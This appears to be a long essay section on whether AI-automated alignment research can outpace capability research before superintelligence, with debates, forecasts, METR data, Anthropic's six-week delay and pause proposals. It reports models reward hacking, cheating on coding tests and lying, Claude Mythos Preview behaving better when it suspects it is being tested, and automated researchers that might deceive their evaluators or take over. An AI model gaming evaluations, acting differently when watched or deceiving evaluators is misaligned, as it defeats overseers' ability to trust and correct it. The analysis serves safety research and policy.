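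Theory could also show when a supervisor's errors shrink from one generation to the next. The theorems about debate address only part of this. A theorem about the whole chain of generations would better answer the objection that the approach is circular than theorems about single steps would, because people could check it before they had to rely on any of the later systems.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Irving

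In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving argued about these questions at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. gustaf posted a transcript in November. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they thought the other would reject. Their first strong disagreement was over Yudkowsky's view that present institutions can't align superintelligence.

Irving and MIRI are closer on how alarming the situation is. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June that the laboratories' plans seem "very dicey" and that the time to slow down has already come. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. Irving does not claim that current understanding is enough, but he thinks people may be able to improve it sufficiently, while Yudkowsky thinks institutions like the present ones can't.

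This difference affects what each could expect from Resolution. Irving hopes that its results, whether obstacles or better algorithms, will change what laboratories do or help people coordinate. If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, a better algorithm would achieve little, because the laboratories would still fail at some other part of the problem. Evidence of an obstacle could be more valuable, because it might help prompt a policy response, and MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive one can avert catastrophe.

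The charge of circularity is especially serious for scalable oversight, which Yudkowsky and Irving then discussed in depth, because models supervise their own training and a fault in the supervisor can shape the system it supervises. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is a huge space of possible algorithms, and he wants theory and small experiments to narrow it down. People can do this before they have a superintelligence to supervise, so the search is not inherently circular. It would become circular if only a highly capable AI could tell which algorithms are good, and nobody yet knows whether that is the case.

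### Christiano's hope that AI will find the answer

Paul Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. He spoke to Patel in November 2026 as a private citizen. By Patel's account, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has a better than even chance of working with superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

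Combining approaches that each have less than even odds of success might improve the overall odds. Still, a plan that relies on AI to find the solution depends on future research by systems that do not exist yet. Such a plan makes automated alignment research seem more necessary, but it does not make the AI researchers more reliable.

It also makes the step-by-step reply hardest to defend, because generations of AI systems would follow one another fastest just when people needed to check each one. Christiano told Patel that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, which he thinks could happen within a year, people will quite likely lose control of the systems along the way. The AI systems would have to find a solution before that point, and people would have to recognise it and use it. Christiano thinks risk assessment and governance are probably not mature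 enough for people even to notice when things start to go wrong.

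## Whether automation speeds capability research more than safety research

Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve alignment during an intelligence explosion. They would have to do it before other AI systems build something nobody can control. A developer with 10,000 automated researchers can assign them to safety research, such as studying deception, or to capability research, such as making training cheaper. Premise 6 is that safety research gains at least as much from this labour as capability research does.

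Speeding up safety and capability research equally is not enough for a developer whose safety research starts behind. On the invented scale used earlier, the capability frontier stands at 70 and the safety range ends at 60. If superintelligence begins at 100, the frontier has 30 points to go and the safety range has 40, so safety research has to move a third faster for both to reach 100 at the same time. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, safety research still has to move a third faster than capability research, and people have a tenth of the time to notice that it is falling short.

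Some protections may not speed up at all. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. They think the order in which AI gains abilities could determine whether automation does more good than harm. If AI gets better at predicting biological attacks before it gets better at helping people carry them out, defenders gain an advantage. But Chan and colleagues suspect safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure.

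### Scores that a model can and cannot fake

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) makes the fullest case that capability research gains more from automation than safety research does. One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. When it came out in 2024, the strongest public model solved about 20% of the problems, and by early 2026 several models solved more than 85%. An automated researcher can change something about a model, read the new score and keep the change if the score rose. Developers can also train models on problems like these, since software can check whether an answer works.

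Lermen argues that a model can't fake high ability. This is a little too strong, because models do cheat on coding tests, but closing the loophole reveals what the model can really do. A model can fake good character for much longer. In audits of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the model said in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, but its internal activity showed signs of the same suspicion in 29%. Suppressing that activity made the model behave modestly worse, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. Anthropic had found the opposite with Opus 4.5, which behaved better once it was less suspicious. An automated researcher that trusted the audit score would therefore have been misled about Mythos Preview but not about Opus 4.5.

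The two fields differ in how much of their work is easy to score. Some safety work is, since Anthropic's agents raised alignment scores in 60 hours, and Lermen mentions a benchmark for methods of interpreting a network's internal workings. Capability research also has parts that are hard to score, such as long-term planning, but there customers help the companies. Irving told 80,000 Hours that developers can learn from how people use a model which kinds of training data it lacks, and then generate or buy that data. Customers notice when a model plans badly, but they are much less likely to notice that it would behave badly in a situation that hasn't come up.

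People also have to read more of the safety research than of the capability research. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. Most of the output would be rough work that nobody needs to read, but while a capability team can often look only at an agent's score, a safety team also has to worry about how the agent got it. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking an automated process after it has been right a few times.

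### Irving's asymmetry of failure

Irving gives a reason for concern that would apply even if both kinds of research went equally well. Once models pass human level, developers will have to rely on models to supervise other models. They will find methods for this by trial and error, and some will fail. If a method fails to produce capability, developers eventually notice that the model is too weak to be useful and fix the problem, losing a generation of models. A failure to produce alignment may instead result in a capable model that takes over before anyone can fix it.

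In Irving's illustration, each new superintelligent model has a 20% chance of a capability failure and a 20% chance of an alignment failure. A developer can try again after a capability failure, so getting five good generations takes 6.25 training runs on average instead of five. Alignment failures allow no second attempt, and the chance of getting through five generations without one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

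| Chance of an alignment failure in each generation | Chance that 5 generations avoid one | Chance that 10 generations avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% |

Suppose that automation halves the risk in each generation, from 20% to 10%, but also lets developers train ten generations in the time that five used to take. The chance of getting through that period rises only from 33% to 35%, because faster capability research offsets almost all of the benefit from safety research.

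These figures apply only if each generation's risk is independent of the others. If the 20% instead reflects doubt about whether a method works at all, and every generation uses that method, a developer who survives the first generation will survive the rest, so the chance of surviving all five is 80%. The calculation also applies only to models that can resist correction. The models of early 2025 that lied and rigged tests were alignment failures too, and developers corrected them. Irving finds this less reassuring than the companies do. He notes that they have tried very hard to eliminate reward hacking and that their released models still do it.

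Irving's interviewer reasonably objected that weak supervision ought to hold back capability as well as alignment, just as a Go program that trains against a weak opponent becomes a bad player. Irving accepts that this could happen and says some people expect capability to stall for this reason. But he expects developers to get past it by tinkering, as AlphaGo's developers did when a strong human beat their program. He also thinks a model able to do a month of difficult software work in a day would already be beyond human level in important ways, and that momentum would carry it further. If capability does stall, safety researchers will get more time without anyone having to choose a slowdown.

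### Alignment results that improve capability

Safety research can also advance AI capabilities. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for getting models to do what people want that also gave companies a product to sell. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, then scores a model's answers during training. Irving recalls that when Christiano and Alec Radford tried the method on language at OpenAI in the summer of 2017, it didn't work. The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* points out that about five years later it became crucial to making language models useful.

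The post predicts that this will happen again with automated researchers. Judging research is hard, and AI systems will find ways to exploit whoever judges it, so a company that wants useful automated researchers will need alignment methods. Scalable oversight may be the alignment method that advances capability most. Irving expects developers to use it to train models on work that people can't judge, which would push capability well past human level.

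Safety research can still narrow the gap when some of it spills over into capabilities. If a result extends the safety range by ten points and moves the capability frontier by four, the gap shrinks by six. A result does harm when it moves the frontier more than the safety range, or when a company uses it as a reason to go faster. Theory probably spills over less than experiments do. A proof that a training method fails under realistic assumptions gives a capability team little to build on, though a proof that some form of debate makes models more accurate would interest that team too.

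This dependence could also help safety. If automated researchers are hard to align, the early ones may try to deceive their evaluators, get caught and prove useless. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* treats this as a good outcome, because capabilities could not then advance until alignment did. This assumes that the evaluators catch them. The post also allows for a much worse case, in which only a more capable system can work out how to align a given one. Capabilities would then always have to advance before alignment could.

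The post recommends building alignment benchmarks that automated researchers can later optimize for, much as they now do with coding benchmarks, because this would help safety without helping capability. The benchmarks would have to stay valid even when an AI system is trying hard to raise its score. One idea is to plant vulnerabilities in a task and see whether the system exploits them. But catching superhuman cheating would require vulnerabilities too subtle for humans to devise, and planting those probably requires help from AI systems that people already trust. The post therefore concludes that no fixed benchmark will be enough and that researchers need a way to keep making new ones.

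### Why safety could gain more

Capability research has had decades of work and large budgets, so its easiest discoveries are probably gone. Alignment may still have many left. Irving points out that experimental work on personas, for example, is only one or two years old, and that nobody has had ten years to write down a solid theory of them. Few of the world's best mathematicians and physicists have ever worked on alignment. If a field has many easy problems and few people, extra labour of any kind should help it more than it helps a crowded field. But nobody knows whether alignment's problems are easy, and a small, young field can also have hard ones.

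Theory's second advantage is that it needs little computing power beyond what the AI systems doing the research use. A capability team with an idea for a better training method eventually has to try it at scale. Chan and colleagues list shortages of computing power among the things that could limit how much automation speeds up AI research.

Suppose a capability project spends half its time waiting for training runs, and AI makes the other half ten times faster. The project now takes 55% as long, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI labour would only double the original speed. An alignment theory project has no training runs to wait for, but people have to choose its definitions and judge its results. If this human work takes 20% of the time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. If it takes 60%, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast,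 less than the capability project.

The comparison depends on whether chips or human judgement are scarcer. Companies can buy more chips, and Lermen uses an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles in well under a year. Nobody can double the number of people with good judgement about alignment that quickly. Premise 6 therefore depends heavily on premise 4. If AI systems become able to make some of those judgements reliably, theory could speed up a great deal. Otherwise, its advantage may last only until more computing capacity comes online.

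### Who decides what the AI systems work on

A developer can reassign 10,000 copies of a model by changing their instructions, whereas it takes months or years to turn an engineer into an alignment researcher. Many plans for automated alignment assume that companies will reassign their models to alignment at the critical moment. Critics doubt this because companies already employ thousands of human researchers and have most of them work on capability. They ask why companies don't put most of these people on alignment now, if it would make sense to put most human-level AI systems on it later.

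The companies might answer that present models are not very dangerous, and that they will change course when models become dangerous. The critics reply that a company's rivals will be only a few months behind then too, so the argument for staying ahead will be just as strong as it is now. They would believe the promise more readily if companies already showed the same priorities. OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised 20% of computing power and, by its members' account, never got close to that, which supports the critics. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run is evidence for the companies, although it doesn't show what Anthropic's AI systems worked on in the meantime.

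Alignment may not need a larger share of research labour. If a company keeps 5% of its research workforce on alignment while that workforce, counting AI systems, grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the number working on alignment rises from 50 to 5,000. The labour available for alignment therefore grows as models become more dangerous and harder to align. But the capability workforce also grows a hundredfold, to 95,000, so whether 5,000 alignment workers are enough depends on how hard alignment is compared with building the next model.

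Extra labour usually brings diminishing returns, which strengthens the case for moving some of the 95,000 to alignment. Irving expects diminishing returns from spending on AI systems in any one area of research. If, for illustration, a field's output grew with the square root of its labour, raising alignment's share of labour from 5% to half would cut capability output by 27% and more than triple alignment output. A company that was a few months ahead could perhaps accept that slowdown for a while. However, the gain in alignment depends on the company finding 50,000 useful things for AI systems to do there. A company without enough good questions, or enough people to review the answers, would waste most of the labour it moved.

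Irving thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in governments, because each company already has enough of them that one more adds little. He would want a last-minute pause of a few months to shift resources towards safety and let companies use less efficient methods. A company in a close race can't use an alignment method that makes training two to ten times slower, but it could if its rivals had to slow down too. He thinks even modest pressure from governments could make this possible.

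### What the laboratories report about their own speed

At a July 2025 workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, experts discussed how to interpret the growing use of AI inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers took it as a sign that fully automated research was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

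The companies still reported different effects in 2026. In September, OpenAI said that its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do, which suggests a large effect, at least on the amount of labour. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some components of the work were being automated while humans remained involved. AI was already generating half of the new code at Google by March, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite.

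AI can write half of the code while hardly speeding up research. If writing code took a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly would speed up the project by only 25%, and time spent reviewing the code could reduce that gain.

Google DeepMind's position then seemed to change. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview published on 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. The effect may have grown since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a contribution too spread out to count as acceleration in that report. A company's formal risk assessment deserves more weight than an interview about its products,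 but the assessment was older, and a few weeks can matter in this field.

A test of premise 6 needs to separate safety research from capability research, and none of these statements does. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether safety teams were gaining as much from AI as other teams. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment shows that agents can make fast progress on one well-scored safety problem, but without a similar figure for a capability problem, it provides little evidence about relative speed.

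Chan and colleagues want companies to start by testing AI systems on both safety and capability research and asking staff on different teams how much faster AI makes them. A better but more expensive method would be to assign tasks at random to people working with or without AI and compare the results. They also recommend tracking how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power, which outsiders could partly estimate from public sources. If these measurements showed safety teams speeding up twofold and capability teams threefold, a company would know that it had to move labour towards safety just to stop the gap from growing faster. Safety teams could also have sped up most on problems that were easy to score. In that case, even if they had sped up more than capability teams, the measurements would overstate how quickly they were approaching an aligned superintelligence.

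## How long the work would take and how much time there is

Premise 7 is that enough calendar time remains. Nobody knows whether this is true, because nobody knows how much research alignment needs or when superintelligence will arrive. But we can use simple arithmetic to work out how long the research would take under different assumptions, and compare the results with current forecasts.

### What a hundredfold speed-up would achieve

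Suppose that AI does a fraction p of the work k times as fast as people would, and the rest goes at its old speed. The overall speed-up is then:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. Suppose a problem would take today's field 30 years and k is 100. If AI can do 70% of the work, its part shrinks from 21 years to two and a half months, but the other nine years remain, so the project takes about nine years. If AI can do 90%, the project takes about 3.3 years, and at 99% it takes about seven months. The table adds a problem ten times smaller and one ten times larger.

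| Time today's field would need | AI does 70% | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 30 years | 9.2 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 300 years | 92 years | 33 years | 6 years |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or k for alignment research. But once AI is this fast, the share of the work it can do matters much more than its speed. In the 30-year example at 90%, making AI infinitely fast would save only another three months, while raising the share to 95% would save a year and a half.

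The work that stays slow would be mostly human judgement, such as deciding whether a definition captures the real problem. More people could do some of it in parallel. But theorists often can't choose the next definition until they have seen where the last one led, and having many more AI results could leave them with more to judge than they have now.

If Irving is right that the mathematics may be shallow enough to work out in six months or a year, the problem is closer to the top row. If alignment needs decades of deep theoretical work, even 90% automation could be too slow.

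The history of debate gives weak evidence about how long the work would take. After researchers found the obfuscated arguments problem, theorists took about five years to produce a partial remedy. If AI had done 90% of that work a hundred times as fast, the whole job would have taken about six and a half months. Six obstacles of the same size, each discovered only after theorists had dealt with the last, would add up to the 30-year problem in the table. The evidence is weak because few people worked on this obstacle and nobody knows how many more there are.

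### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely used measure of how quickly AI is improving at long tasks. The measure is based on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour.

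In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. If the trend continued, the longest horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027, and more than a working year by the end of 2028.

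The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Tasks that take people ten times as long are also not always harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to what METR assumed, so the finding casts more doubt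 on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

Most of the tasks have checkable answers, which is a bigger problem for forecasting alignment research. Irving complained to 80,000 Hours that he could find no curve showing how fast models were improving at tasks without checkable answers. METR's November update included a few such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but Irving still doesn't have a curve precise enough to extrapolate.

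Real work inside the companies also looks harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates that extend METR's measurements using general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such estimates predict. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. It doesn't show that superintelligence is far off, because AI that fails at many of a company's tasks can still speed up its research a great deal.

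### Forecasts of superintelligence

Irving gave his forecast of two to three years in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects models to master fuzzy tasks as companies keep collecting data on more kinds of work, with increasing help from the models themselves, rather than through a sudden leap. For example, a model can't practise on a manager's written account of a merger, but it might turn the account into an exercise that another model can attempt thousands of times.

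His interviewer objected that learning to run a company or an election campaign this way might take ten years. Irving agreed that it could and said he hoped it would take ten or twenty. But he thinks some of the planning skill models learn from programming and research carries over to other work, and that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on data can probably fill the gaps. He also expects people to still be arguing about when superintelligence will arrive a week before someone trains one.

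Christiano's timeline is shorter. In mid-November he told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He has in mind a rapid intelligence explosion. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides evidence that such an explosion may be starting. Anthropic had given METR unusual access to its internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast, and that this was probably mostly because of AI.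 At double speed, progress that used to take three years takes 18 months. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate, and METR itself was very unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward because of the report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

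The group's forecasts have moved before. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had switched to extrapolating how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers because, they wrote, nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation. All these revisions went in the same direction, but forecasts that change this much within a year could easily be wrong by several years.

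Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that an explosion is so close. He and Kokotajlo discussed this with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. They mainly disagreed about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed number of chips. Each improvement produces better AI, which finds more improvements, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is thin and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years. His median date for full automation of human work is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a software-only singularity above 50%, because he expects AI to automate AI research fully, probably in 2027, and then to remove its own remaining weaknesses quickly. Both think even a 10–20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

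With Erdil's median date, AI would have to do only 70% of the work to finish the 30-year problem in time. With Irving's forecast, 90% would be slightly too little. But the share AI can do is probably linked to the date. AI that could do 99% of alignment research, including nearly all the judgement, could probably do nearly all of capability research as well. The seven months in the table would then begin at about the point where Kokotajlo expects capabilities to take off, and alignment would have to be finished during the explosion or a pause.

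The most dangerous combination is AI that can dramatically speed up capability research while people still make most of the judgements in alignment. METR's results for November are closer to this than to AI doing 99% of the work, since they show models that are strong on checkable tasks and weak on judgement.

### What a lead could buy

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can stop capability work for a while without losing its lead. It could advance at their pace until the next step looked too dangerous, then use all its chips for alignment work until the rivals caught up.

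An analysis from 2023 gives rough numbers for this plan. Suppose the developer's chips can produce 20 million tokens a second, and 100 tokens of AI work are worth one second of a researcher's time. A team of ten copies of the AI, each writing 50 tokens a second, would then work five times as fast as a researcher. It would also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it would do 15 months of a researcher's work in a month. The chips could run 40,000 of these teams at once, so each month of lead would give the developer as much work as 40,000 researchers do in 15 months.

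The figure of 100 tokens is little more than a guess, and if the true number is 1,000, the same chips do a tenth as much work. But the larger uncertainty is again about people. During a three-month lead, each AI team does 45 months of work while the people supervising them do three. If AI can do 90% of the 30-year problem, people still have three years of work to do, and a three-month lead covers about 8% of that.

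A lead is worth more if people have done some of the slow work beforehand. If theorists spend the next two years choosing definitions and writing down well-posed questions, the AI teams could have mostly proofs left to find. This is a reason to fund theory now even if AI will later do most of it, since the AI teams would otherwise have to wait for people when time is short.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A single American company could therefore usually stop for at most a few months before its American rivals caught up, unless they stopped too.

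A developer could also lose its lead overnight if a rival stole its model's parameters. The developer would then mainly have brought superintelligence forward for everyone. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak for them to hold back a very powerful model safely, because it might leak or be stolen. He wants them to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect both their models and their research secrets. Otherwise, they might no longer be able to slow down during an intelligence explosion, even if they could see that their models were going wrong.

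### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it because the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for these models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

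Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much the six-week pause meant. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

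The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues. For the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimated the effects of both the delay and a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out one of 14 days.

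| Measure | Median delay, by the AI Futures Project's estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

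Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low and stresses that all of them are very uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are so short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If it makes them 90% as productive as the new one would, each 14-day wait delays progress by less than a day and a half.

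Amodei claimed in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the essay's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85.

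Whether four extra months would matter depends on how far along the research is. They would cover about a tenth of the 3.3 years in the 90% example, but more than half of the seven months in the 99% example. The length of the delay also doesn't capture everything Anthropic did. If it uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, it protects any lead it may later want to use for alignment research.

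### Irving's case for slowing down now

When 80,000 Hours asked Irving for the right time to slow down, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably show it had already passed. He thinks superintelligence is too close for anyone to benefit from picking the perfect moment.

A developer with a lead could reasonably slow down early, even though a month's pause would produce more alignment research later, when AI can do more of it. Waiting assumes that the developer will recognise the last safe moment and still be able to stop. Irving expects disagreement about timing to last until the end, and Christiano doubts that companies could notice the danger in time.

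Irving's other argument is that training methods that produce aligned models may be two to ten times slower than those that don't. If an ordinary training run takes three months and the company can't get more chips, a method that is twice as slow adds three months, one five times as slow adds a year, and one ten times as slow adds 27 months. A company that is three months ahead could use only the first without falling behind, unless something slows its rivals as well.

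He is not very worried about the economic cost of a slowdown. He thinks people have barely begun to learn what current models can do, so users would keep finding better ways to use them even if developers trained no new models for ten years. He admits that a slowdown would give up real benefits, because stronger models would do more things better and probably more cheaply.

A slowdown would also hold back automated alignment research. If capability work stopped completely, the AI systems working on alignment would stop improving too, though people could still learn to use them better. If today's systems can do only 70% of the work, the 30-year problem would need a pause of about nine years. This is one way to understand the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping. A partial slowdown might let AI do a growing share of the research,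 but superintelligence would keep getting closer.

### Competition and enforcement

Amodei favours slowing down but rejects a pause. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

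Lifland answers that making AI safe will take much longer than America's lead over China will last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary anyway. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race whatever happened, the project would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

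*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement employees signed in July, says individual companies don't act because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no technical or governance tools for slowing everyone at once. Its published count was 1,386 signatories. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, warned that the plan works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

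Irving thinks coordination is more achievable than this suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people would have to agree, including the heads of the laboratories, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He said that a company that slowed down alone might bring the others much closer to agreeing, but that no laboratory chief wants to hear this. He sees some merit in the argument for acting only together, but says it is also very convenient for the chiefs.

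Ten people could agree to slow down and still not know whether the others were keeping their word. Irving would combine technical monitoring with human audits and inspections, and he accepts that no agreement would slow every laboratory equally. Governments would also need a rule that inspectors could apply. Amodei wants governments to be able to block training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects constant disputes, because nobody can yet assess such risks well. He thinks caps on the computing power companies use for AI research are more promising.

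Inspectors could probably count chips more reliably than they could judge whether a model is safe. But a company under a cap could still look for better ways to use the chips it had, which is how a software-only singularity would begin. If Erdil is right that this kind of progress would soon stall, a cap at today's level could delay superintelligence by years. If Kokotajlo is right, governments would have to set the cap far below what companies already use.
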